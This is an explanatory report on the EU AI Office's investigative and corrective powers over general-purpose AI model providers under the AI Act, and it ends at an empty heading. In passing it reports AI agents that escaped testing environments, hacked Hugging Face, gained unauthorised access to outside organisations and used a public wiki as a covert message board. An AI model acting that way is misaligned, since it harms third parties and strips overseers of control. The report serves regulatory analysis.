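# The AI Office's investigative and corrective powers over providers of general-purpose AI models

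## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and who enforces them

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the large models used in chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from these companies, test their models, order changes, require a company to take a model off the EU market, and impose fines. These powers come from the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which the EU adopted in 2024.

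Most of the Act concerns AI systems, roughly the finished products that people use, and grades them by the risk of each use. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for others, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. A model with no single purpose is hard to grade this way, since one customer may use it to write poems and another to screen job applicants. Chapter V of the Act deals with such models separately and places duties on their providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on Chapter V gives practical reasons for this approach: businesses that build on a model need to know what it can and cannot do, the training data may include copyrighted work, and some models may pose risks to the EU market as a whole.

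### Which models and which companies

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, and it sets no numerical threshold. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the wording with the latest changes marked.

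Under the European Commission's guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic operations performed by a computer) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission, that much computation is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. The test is only approximate, because a model above the threshold may still lack the generality that the Act requires, and a model below it may have enough. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that reads the definition differently should expect to have to defend its reading.

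The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. They apply whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever it is based. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. The Commission interprets this broadly to include downloads, cloud services, apps with the model inside, and access through an API (an interface through which a customer's software calls the model). It also includes some internal uses, so the duties can apply to models that a company never sells.

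The Act's reach outside the EU is less certain. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference site on the Act, thinks the Act could well cover a provider that offers its model only outside the EU, if a customer there builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe. Its reason is that Recital 97 extends the model rules to models that form part of a system. The Institute concedes that this has yet to be confirmed in practice.

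Under the guidelines, a business that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Most businesses that fine-tune a model therefore remain "downstream providers", the Act's term for those who build AI systems on top of a model. A business that does exceed the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

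### Models with systemic risk

The heavier duties, and much of the argument about the AI Office's powers, concern a smaller class of general-purpose AI models, those with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities" that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold changes as the field advances.

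A relative standard is hard to apply to a model that is still in training, so the law also uses a numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official consolidated text, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines for general-purpose models. Training computation is only a proxy for capability, but a developer can usually estimate it in advance. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it, so the Commission can be notified well before the model's public release.

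A provider can challenge the presumption by arguing, with its notification, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, and a challenge does not suspend them. They end when the provider is told that the Commission has accepted its argument, and continue if the Commission rejects it.

The threshold can also miss models, because better algorithms and more efficient hardware may let a developer reach the same capabilities with less computation. The Commission must therefore update the threshold when technology requires it. It can also use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation if it has new and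 detailed reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### What providers must do

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's official text of the Act, sets duties for every provider, though those who release a model openly are exempt from some of them. A provider must keep technical documentation on the model, including how it was trained and tested and the results of its evaluations, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content, using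 a template from the AI Office.

Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. This gives the AI Office a contact inside the EU. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why.

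Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behaviour. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible remedies. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

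| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, free and open-source | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative (providers from outside the EU) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
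| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To count as free and open-source, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, change and distribute the model. Its parameters, and information on its architecture and use, must also be public. The Commission adds that the provider must not charge for the model. The provider of a model with systemic risk has the full set of duties even if the model is open-source.

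Article 53(3) adds a general duty to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities. The Future of Life Institute counts it among a group of procedural duties that matter for enforcement because they govern how a provider must behave once the AI Office starts asking questions.

### The Code of Practice

The duties are broad enough that "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" could mean a great deal of work or rather little. The Act leaves the detail to codes of practice, which industry, academics and civil society draw up with the AI Office's help. The code for general-purpose models is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025. It is voluntary and sets out specific steps a provider can take to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers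 of the most advanced models have signed it.

Signing the Code helps a provider, but it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as the Future of Life Institute points out. Providers will gain that presumption by following official European technical standards, once these exist, for the duties the standards cover. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and will give them "increased trust". The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission could revise this enforcement policy. Providers that do not sign must show by other means that they comply, and explain to the Commission why those means are adequate.

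### Why the Commission enforces the rules

Member states enforce most of the AI Act. Their market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, police most AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid model because the Commission shares the work. For general-purpose models, however, Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the relevant rules, which are in Chapter V.

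The official reason for enforcing these rules at EU level is to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies at Union level", according to *Recital 162* in the Act's explanatory preamble. The definition of systemic risk suggests a further reason. A model offered through one interface can reach every member state on the same day, and a risk that spreads through everything built on it will also cross borders. If national authorities enforced the rules, all twenty-seven would need specialists able to test such a model, and they might reach different verdicts on it.

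A national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system without information about the underlying model can request it from the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. National authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a provider when this is necessary and proportionate to help them do their own work. Downstream providers may complain directly to the AI Office. They are well placed to notice problems because they have the provider's documentation and work with the model every day.

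Ordinary citizens have no direct route to the Commission for complaints about a model. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority, and the Future of Life Institute suggests that such a complaint might concern a model and that the authority could then raise it with the Commission. That reading is plausible but untested, and the article's reference to the "relevant" authority may limit complaints to the AI systems that the authority oversees.

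Three bodies appear throughout the enforcement rules, and only one of them takes decisions.

Under Article 3(47), the AI Office is a "function" of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and every mention of the Office in the Act means the Commission. The Commission must entrust the enforcement work to the Office, but a demand from the Office is legally a demand from the Commission.

The AI Board has one representative from each member state, one of whom chairs it. The AI Office attends without a vote and provides the secretariat. The Board advises on how to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but the articles on enforcement do not give the Board a veto.

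The scientific panel consists of independent experts whom the Commission selects. They must have no ties to AI providers that would compromise their independence, take instructions from no one, and publish a declaration of interests. Their strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal, reasoned warning that the panel can send to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute.

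### When the rules and powers took effect

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, according to the European Commission. The duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. The AI Office used that year to gather information from providers and to hold "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges about how a provider assesses and reduces systemic risks. If signatories of the Code had not yet carried out every commitment, the Office still treated them as acting in good faith.

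That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers of investigation, correction and punishment took effect. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for using some of these powers, covering model evaluations and the proceedings that may end in a fine. It dates from 20 July 2026 and has been in force since 10 August.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law of 8 July 2026 amending the Act, kept the August start date for the powers over model providers, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini confirmed in an August 2026 client alert. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products. It also added to the AI Office's workload by making it responsible for supervising some AI systems.

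A provider that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the rules. A single company may therefore have one model that is fully subject to the rules and an older one, still on sale, that is not yet. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models qualify for the later deadline and to record their reasoning. The exemption matters less as companies replace their older models.

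The AI Office prefers to begin with the informal dialogues, which it calls its "first tool of choice". If these do not suffice, the Commission can formally request documents and information from a provider under Article 91. If it still cannot judge whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can then tell the provider under Article 93 to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or defying any of the earlier demands.

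## Three views of how the powers should be used

The AI Act sets out what each of these steps can involve but largely leaves the Commission to decide when to take them. Three views have emerged on how it should use this discretion. The Commission wants to talk to providers first and use its formal powers when talks fall short. A leading member of the European Parliament and several researchers and campaigners want it to use the powers early and visibly. Industry bodies want it to keep closely to the wording of the Act, give providers a fair chance to defend themselves and protect their secrets. Some lawyers share the industry bodies' doubts about how far the powers reach.

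The argument became more urgent in the summer of 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google disclosed a similar case in September.

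### Cooperation first

The European Commission promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a year before it could enforce anything. Informal cooperation should begin while a model is still in training. Providers of models with systemic risk should then report to the AI Office without being asked. If formal proceedings follow, the AI Office expects the provider to keep cooperating, for example through a structured dialogue, the Act's name for talks that the Office may open before it uses certain formal powers.

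Under the guidelines, the early cooperation is meant to help providers comply and to let their models reach the market on time. It is also practical, because a provider has the training records and test results for its model and employs the people who built it. The AI Office starts with none of this, so its quickest way to understand a model is usually to ask those people. Speed matters too, because companies replace their models within months and a disputed decision can spend years in court. A fix agreed in a meeting may reach users while they are still using the model.

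In the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) also warns providers outside the Code of Practice that they may face more requests for information and model access, "because the AI Office will have less of an understanding" of how they comply. The first round of formal requests, in August 2026, followed similar reasoning. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, said that some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

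Under the guidelines, providers also do not have to retrain models from before August 2025 where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, provided they disclose and justify this. A company releasing its first model with systemic risk can expect "particular consideration". The Commission intends to bear in mind that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may at first be inconsistent.

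The approach continued after the powers took effect. Shortly beforehand, the European Commission wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", since the AI Office would continue its technical compliance dialogues and, if anything, intensify them. Providers seem to have found the earlier period comfortable. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, calls the supervision up to August "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

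Commission officials deny that starting with dialogue makes them lenient. Virkkunen had said before August that "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that he also raised the possibility of recalling a model "in extreme cases", a possibility the Commission had not previously raised in public over specific incidents. The threat supports the case for dialogue because a provider has more reason to answer an informal question if a formal one may follow.

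The Commission also says it needs no new law. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson, asked about the proposal, said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. In October Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026). The Commission bases its position on providers' duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. In its view, those risks include loss of control over a model, and the duty applies from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. The duty sets out what providers must do but leaves open whether the AI Office can enforce it against a model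 still in testing, and whether the office has enough staff to try.

The way the Commission handled the summer's incidents shows what it means by a staged approach. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin. On this view, the Commission should now study the answers, return to informal talks if the answers are good enough, and test the models or order changes if they are not. Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin on 14 October that "we stand ready to take all necessary steps", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

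Talks, however, depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal, and they help little with incidents the AI Office has not heard about. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required on an incident in May, when its models got out of their testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

### Early and firm use

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament and its lead negotiator on the AI Act, made a similar complaint about the Hugging Face hack. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that he said the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Benifei agrees with the Commission that the law is strong enough. He told Soares that the AI Office can get access to models, have them independently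 evaluated, require mitigation and ultimately restrict or recall dangerous ones. He wants the Commission to provide the "political backing, resources, and technical expertise to act immediately". He also wants clearer rules "to disincentivize corporate irresponsibility", with enforcement and fines large enough to deter, but he would not ban research.

The fullest argument for using the powers early came in May 2026, before the AI Office had them. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Christoph (2026) argued that the office's first months would shape how much providers invest in compliance for years to come. Companies have to guess what the regulator will check, and early on they have little to go on except what it does. If the AI Office waits for a specific failure before it uses a power, companies will conclude that it intends to use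 that power only rarely. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, draws on the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

He proposed that the AI Office send a request to every signatory of the Code of Practice around the start of August, asking each to show how it was keeping its commitments. Because every signatory would receive one, a request would not imply suspicion. The requests would also reveal shortcomings before they "harden into accepted practice".

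He argued that companies outside the Code should visibly face more scrutiny. Meta is the most prominent of them, and it has less reason to sign if the AI Office never sends the extra requests mentioned in the guidelines.

Christoph's third proposal is about structured dialogue. Under Article 93, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. Christoph thinks that using this mechanism early could produce "substantive outcomes without years of litigation", and the Commission makes a similar case for talking to providers. But he says the talks must end in something enforceable, because if they yield only "vague assurances without binding force", providers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

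The Commission has since done part of what he asked. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, as Virkkunen confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, considers such requests necessary, but only as a start. He wrote that on their own they "are not enough to enforce the AI Act", as Soares reports. A request gets the AI Office the provider's own account of its model, and checking that account may require an independent test.

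Uuk (2026) gives broader reasons in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Institute's response to a Commission consultation that spring. Uuk argues that failures in a model "can propagate rapidly" to the businesses that build on it and to their users. Those businesses bear much of the cost but have little commercial power over the provider, and may fear losing access to the model if they complain. The public knows even less than these businesses, and unless the Commission publishes something about its evaluations, journalists, campaigners and members of the European Parliament cannot judge whether it is enforcing the Act well.

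He therefore supported the Commission's plans for deep access to models and for urgent orders before a case is complete. He also asked for more than the draft offered, including published summaries of evaluation findings, with trade secrets removed, and a clear basis for repeated penalties while a breach continues. The Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it gives more weight to those risks than to the burden on providers.

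Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at the AI Accountability Lab of Trinity College Dublin, is more interested in preventing further incidents than in punishing providers for past ones. He considers restricting a model's sale one of the strongest tools in the Act, but a provider can reply that it has fixed the problem or moved on to a different model. He suggests checking whether companies keep the promises they made in the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also thinks the Commission should make clear what safeguards it could require, which might include limits on a model's internet access until its provider has solved a safety problem.

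Together, these proposals would have the Commission follow up its requests with its own evaluations, make companies' promises binding, publish what it can and fine those that break the rules.

Supporters of this view can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code, and that the incidents happened anyway. But the RubyGems incident took place in May and the Hugging Face hack became public in July, before the Commission could compel providers to act. These cases show the limits of talks without enforcement powers, but they leave open whether talks can work now that a provider knows a formal demand may follow.

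### Legal restraint

Industry bodies made their case most fully in April 2026, in the same consultation on the Commission's draft procedural rules, which became Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. Respondents included CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, and BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI.

They start from the premise that the Commission has only the powers that EU lawmakers gave it. It can write detailed rules for using those powers, but, as CCIA Europe put it, "an implementing regulation cannot extend beyond the powers granted". The association thought the draft went beyond those powers in several places, and it asked the Commission to delete the provision on interim measures, the urgent orders that Uuk had welcomed.

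Abbady and van den Bosch, in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, describe the Act as primarily product safety law. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, also calls it "product legislation", built around moments such as a product's arrival on the market. Such a law applies more easily to a defective model on sale than to one that breaks out of a test. Gori told Soares that using the powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". He is not asking for leniency, though, and also wonders whether a company should be able to excuse itself by saying that it never wanted an accident, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent one.

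The industry bodies also insist that each demand be proportionate, meaning no more intrusive than its purpose requires. CCIA Europe wanted the rules to make clear that access to a model is "only a measure of last resort". BSA asked for a structured dialogue before every request for access, because talks might show that the provider's documents already contain the answers the Commission needs. If the AI Office still needed to test the model, both wanted it to use an API or a controlled environment where possible.

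Their greatest worry is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and adapt it for other purposes. BSA calls weights "core proprietary assets" and points out that they attract hostile states and organised crime. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to guard the weights against theft, and every additional person with access makes that harder. The concern extends beyond companies' commercial interests, since the theft of a very capable model could itself create a systemic risk. BSA also fears that governments with weaker legal safeguards would cite the EU's example when making similar demands.

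Another concern is that an order against a provider could disrupt businesses that have done nothing wrong, because many products can depend on one model. Uuk argues instead that this dependence is why the Commission must be able to act fast, since a model's faults can spread quickly through those products.

The industry bodies think the Commission should first ask for documents, then talk to the provider, and then test the model through an API. It should go further only if it can explain in writing why it needs to. They also think a company facing a fine should have more time to respond than the draft allowed, and BSA thinks the company should have the chance of an oral hearing.

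Both associations have an interest in limiting the powers, and BSA's members include one of the two companies that the Commission is investigating over the incidents. The Act still supports much of their argument. Article 92 requires the Commission to state the legal basis, purpose and reasons when it requests access to a model, and Article 78 limits it to data that it strictly needs. The text gives less support for treating evaluations as a "last resort", because the Commission may also carry them out to investigate systemic risks, as CCIA Europe acknowledges. BSA's proposal would require a dialogue that the Act leaves to the AI Office's discretion.

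### Common ground and six disputes

The three views overlap in some respects. None of their proponents disputes that the Commission has real powers over providers, and all expect it to look at documents before inspecting a model. They all see a use for structured dialogue, though Christoph values it for the binding commitments it can produce and BSA for the inspections it might avoid. Uuk and CCIA Europe both want stricter rules on the outside experts who evaluate models. Uuk is mainly concerned that experts may be too close to AI companies, and CCIA Europe that they may have ties to a provider's competitors or leak its secrets.

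The three views differ over which mistake would be worse. If the AI Office acts too late, a dangerous model may stay in use and other companies may learn that they can ignore the rules. If it acts too soon, it may expose valuable secrets, disrupt businesses that depend on the model, or lose in court and have its powers narrowed. Moving one step at a time reduces the risk of acting too soon, but it protects the public only if the AI Office can take the next step quickly when a provider's answers are poor.

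This disagreement lies behind six more specific disputes:

- Should the AI Office send formal requests for information as a matter of routine, or only when informal talks have failed?
- When it evaluates a model, is access through an API normally enough, or may it also demand the weights and the same access as the provider's own staff?
- How serious must a risk be, and how strong the evidence, before the Commission can order changes or take a model off the market?
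- Do the powers reach a model that its provider has not released but that has already caused harm outside the laboratory?
- Are the fines large enough to deter the biggest companies, and do providers get a fair hearing before the Commission imposes them?
- Does the AI Office have the staff, expertise and political support to use any of these powers against companies that know far more about their models than it does?

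## Requests for information and structured dialogue

To judge whether a provider complies with the rules, the AI Office has to know how the provider trains, tests and protects its models, and most of that evidence is in the provider's files. The Office can ask for it informally, as it did throughout the first year, or formally under Article 91. Either way, it receives the provider's own account. BSA expects documents and talks will often settle the matter without a test of the model, while Uuk thinks requests alone cannot enforce the Act. How well requests work depends largely on whether the Office can check the answers against other sources, and on what it can do to a company that stays silent or misleads it.

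### What can start an inquiry

Article 89 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to take the actions it needs to monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they keep to an approved code of practice. The Office does not need to suspect a breach first, so it can send routine questions to every provider without a complaint or incident to justify them.

Downstream providers can also prompt an inquiry, because Article 89(2) gives them a right to complain that a model's provider has broken the rules. They must give a contact point for the provider, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why they think the provider has infringed them. They can add evidence they have gathered themselves. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints on 31 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose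 AI models* (2026), complaints may concern any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55. A business that cannot get proper documentation from its supplier would have an obvious case, but it will rarely know how well the supplier protects its model's weights or tests for dangerous capabilities. The Act does not oblige the AI Office to open an inquiry when it receives a complaint.

The scientific panel can issue a qualified alert under Article 90. It needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and give a contact point for the provider. Once the AI Office has informed the AI Board, the Commission may use any of its powers over providers to assess the matter, but the alert does not oblige it to act.

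Under Article 91(3), the scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a provider a request for information, if the panel substantiates the need and the information is necessary and proportionate for its work. Independent experts may recognise a danger early, but they do not normally see a company's internal test results, and this power gives them an indirect way to do so. Most of the panel's members work in academia and serve renewable terms of 24 months, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. At a special meeting on 9 October 2026, they discussed incidents in which developers lost control of models, how far people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. The panel met again on 23 November, for the first time in person, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

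National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers too, when an investigation of their own depends on it.

Providers of models with systemic risk must themselves report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines. A signatory should send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and within two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The system works only if the provider notices the incident and admits to it. OpenAI filed no report in the RubyGems case, and researchers made the attack public in September, about four months after it happened.

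A report can also arrive late or say too little. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Cornelißen notes that Regnier, the Commission spokesman, would not say when the report had arrived, although OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks. Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

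People inside or close to a company may know what its reports leave out. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a whistleblower tool that lets people who work with model providers securely report possible violations. Anyone can use a separate complaint tool, but only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

Employees' reports and customers' complaints give the AI Office something to compare with a provider's answers. They may reveal gaps that the provider's own documents would not show.

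### What the Commission may ask for

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55. The Commission can also request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

On the most natural reading, the necessity test applies to the additional information. Providers must already prepare the standard documentation for the AI Office, so the Commission only needs to ask for it. If it wants more, such as raw test logs or safety committee minutes, it must be able to explain how the material bears on compliance. The article does not list what "additional information" can include, so the Commission has considerable discretion over what to request.

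Under Article 91, the Commission may request information only to assess a provider's compliance or on behalf of the scientific panel. This power is narrower than the power to evaluate a model, which the Commission can also use to investigate a systemic risk. The difference is slight for the most advanced models, because their providers must assess and reduce such risks, so almost any question about a risk is also a question about compliance. For an ordinary model, the Commission would find it harder to justify questions about dangerous capabilities, unless it wanted to find out whether the model belonged in the systemic-risk class.

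The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Commission wants, and set a deadline. It must also mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The article sets no minimum or maximum for the deadline.

The provider or its representative must then supply the information. If the provider is a company, the answer must come from people authorised to represent it by law or under its statutes, so the company cannot later dismiss the answer as one employee's opinion. A lawyer may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains "fully responsible" if the information is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

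Article 91 does not allow the Commission to search a provider's offices or interview its staff. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that officials may "question company staff", but neither Article 91 nor the articles on evaluations and measures contain such a power. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists only requests for information, access to models, corrective measures and fines.

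JURIST may be referring to finished AI systems. The original Act gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems that a company builds on its own model, and EU law on product checks lets such authorities enter business premises. Those rules might cover a chatbot, but they would not cover the model behind it.

The AI Act does not give the Commission some investigative powers that are ordinary in other fields. In competition cases, the Commission can arrive unannounced at a company's offices, copy its records and ask staff to explain them, so officials can look for documents the company would prefer to hide. Under the AI Act, it has to work out what to ask for and then rely on the provider to search its own files honestly.

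### Whether a provider has to answer

The AI Office's first formal letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, who says the request was "not as simple as the title may suggest". The term has a precise meaning in EU competition law. Under Regulation 1/2003, which governs investigations of cartels and abuses of market power, the Commission can seek information from a company by sending a simple request, which the company is free to ignore, or by adopting a formal decision, which the company must obey. The Digital Services Act has the same two forms. Article 91 of the AI Act has only one form and doesn't use either name for it.

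| | Simple request in competition law | Decision in competition law | Request under Article 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for not answering | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine for an incomplete answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine for a false or misleading answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must mention the right to go to court | No | Yes | No |

A company that wanted to treat the letters as voluntary could find some support in the text. Article 91(5) requires that the provider "shall supply the information requested", but the competition regulation applies almost the same sentence to both forms of request, including simple requests, which a company may ignore. Article 91(4) also resembles the rule for simple requests, because it requires the Commission to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers and does not mention fines for failing to reply.

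Article 101 is a better guide because it allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply with a request under Article 91, as well as one that answers falsely. Competition law has no such penalty for ignoring a simple request. The most convincing reading is therefore that every request under Article 91 is binding, whatever its title. Christoph takes the same view, which is consistent with Virkkunen's earlier statement, reported by Agence Europe, that requests would become mandatory.

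The Commission still seems willing to give companies a second chance to answer a request for information. According to Euractiv, it can send a second request if the first goes unanswered, and the company risks a fine if it fails to answer that one. Article 91 does not require a second request, but sending one would be prudent because a company fined after the first could argue in court that the title had led it to believe an answer was optional.

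### Structured dialogue

Structured dialogue is the formal counterpart of the technical compliance dialogues that the AI Office already holds with providers. The Office may open a structured dialogue before it sends a request for information (Article 91(2)), before it asks for access to a model (Article 92(7)), and before the Commission requires a provider to take a measure (Article 93(2)).

In all three places, the Act says that the AI Office "may" start a structured dialogue, so it can go straight to the formal step and a provider has no right to insist on talks first. For this reason, BSA asked the Commission to make the dialogue compulsory before any request for access. Cornelißen writes that a structured dialogue comes "as a rule" before an order under Article 93. That may become the Commission's usual practice, but the Act does not require it.

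Article 91 does not specify what the structured dialogue should cover. The AI Office could use it to learn which records a provider keeps and under what names, so that the request for information can name specific documents. A precise request is harder to answer vaguely and can spare the provider a search through irrelevant files.

Under Article 92, the Office can use the dialogue to learn about the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risks and its other procedures for reducing them before asking for access to a model. The provider might show that one of its tests already covers the Office's concern, although the Office might still want to repeat the test.

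In the dialogue under Article 93, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

The fine for misleading information is tied to requests under Article 91, so it probably does not cover what a company says in talks with the AI Office. The Commission could argue instead that a company that misled it had broken its general duty to cooperate under Article 53(3), but that would be harder to prove than a false sentence in a signed reply. The AI Office therefore has good reason to ask for important answers again in a formal written request.

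Informal requests had mixed results before August 2026. In January, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the leading commercial developers had described their training data only broadly. Hugging Face and other open-source providers, with fewer resources than the largest companies, had already published detailed summaries. The Commission could not yet enforce the duty to publish a summary, and some companies also did not answer its informal questions about copyright.

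Dialogue did get some results on security. Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents, Reuters reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies then handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Getting access to Anthropic's model took three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). That is a long time for a model that its developer may soon replace, and no provision of the AI Act would have let ENISA demand access sooner.

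### The first formal requests

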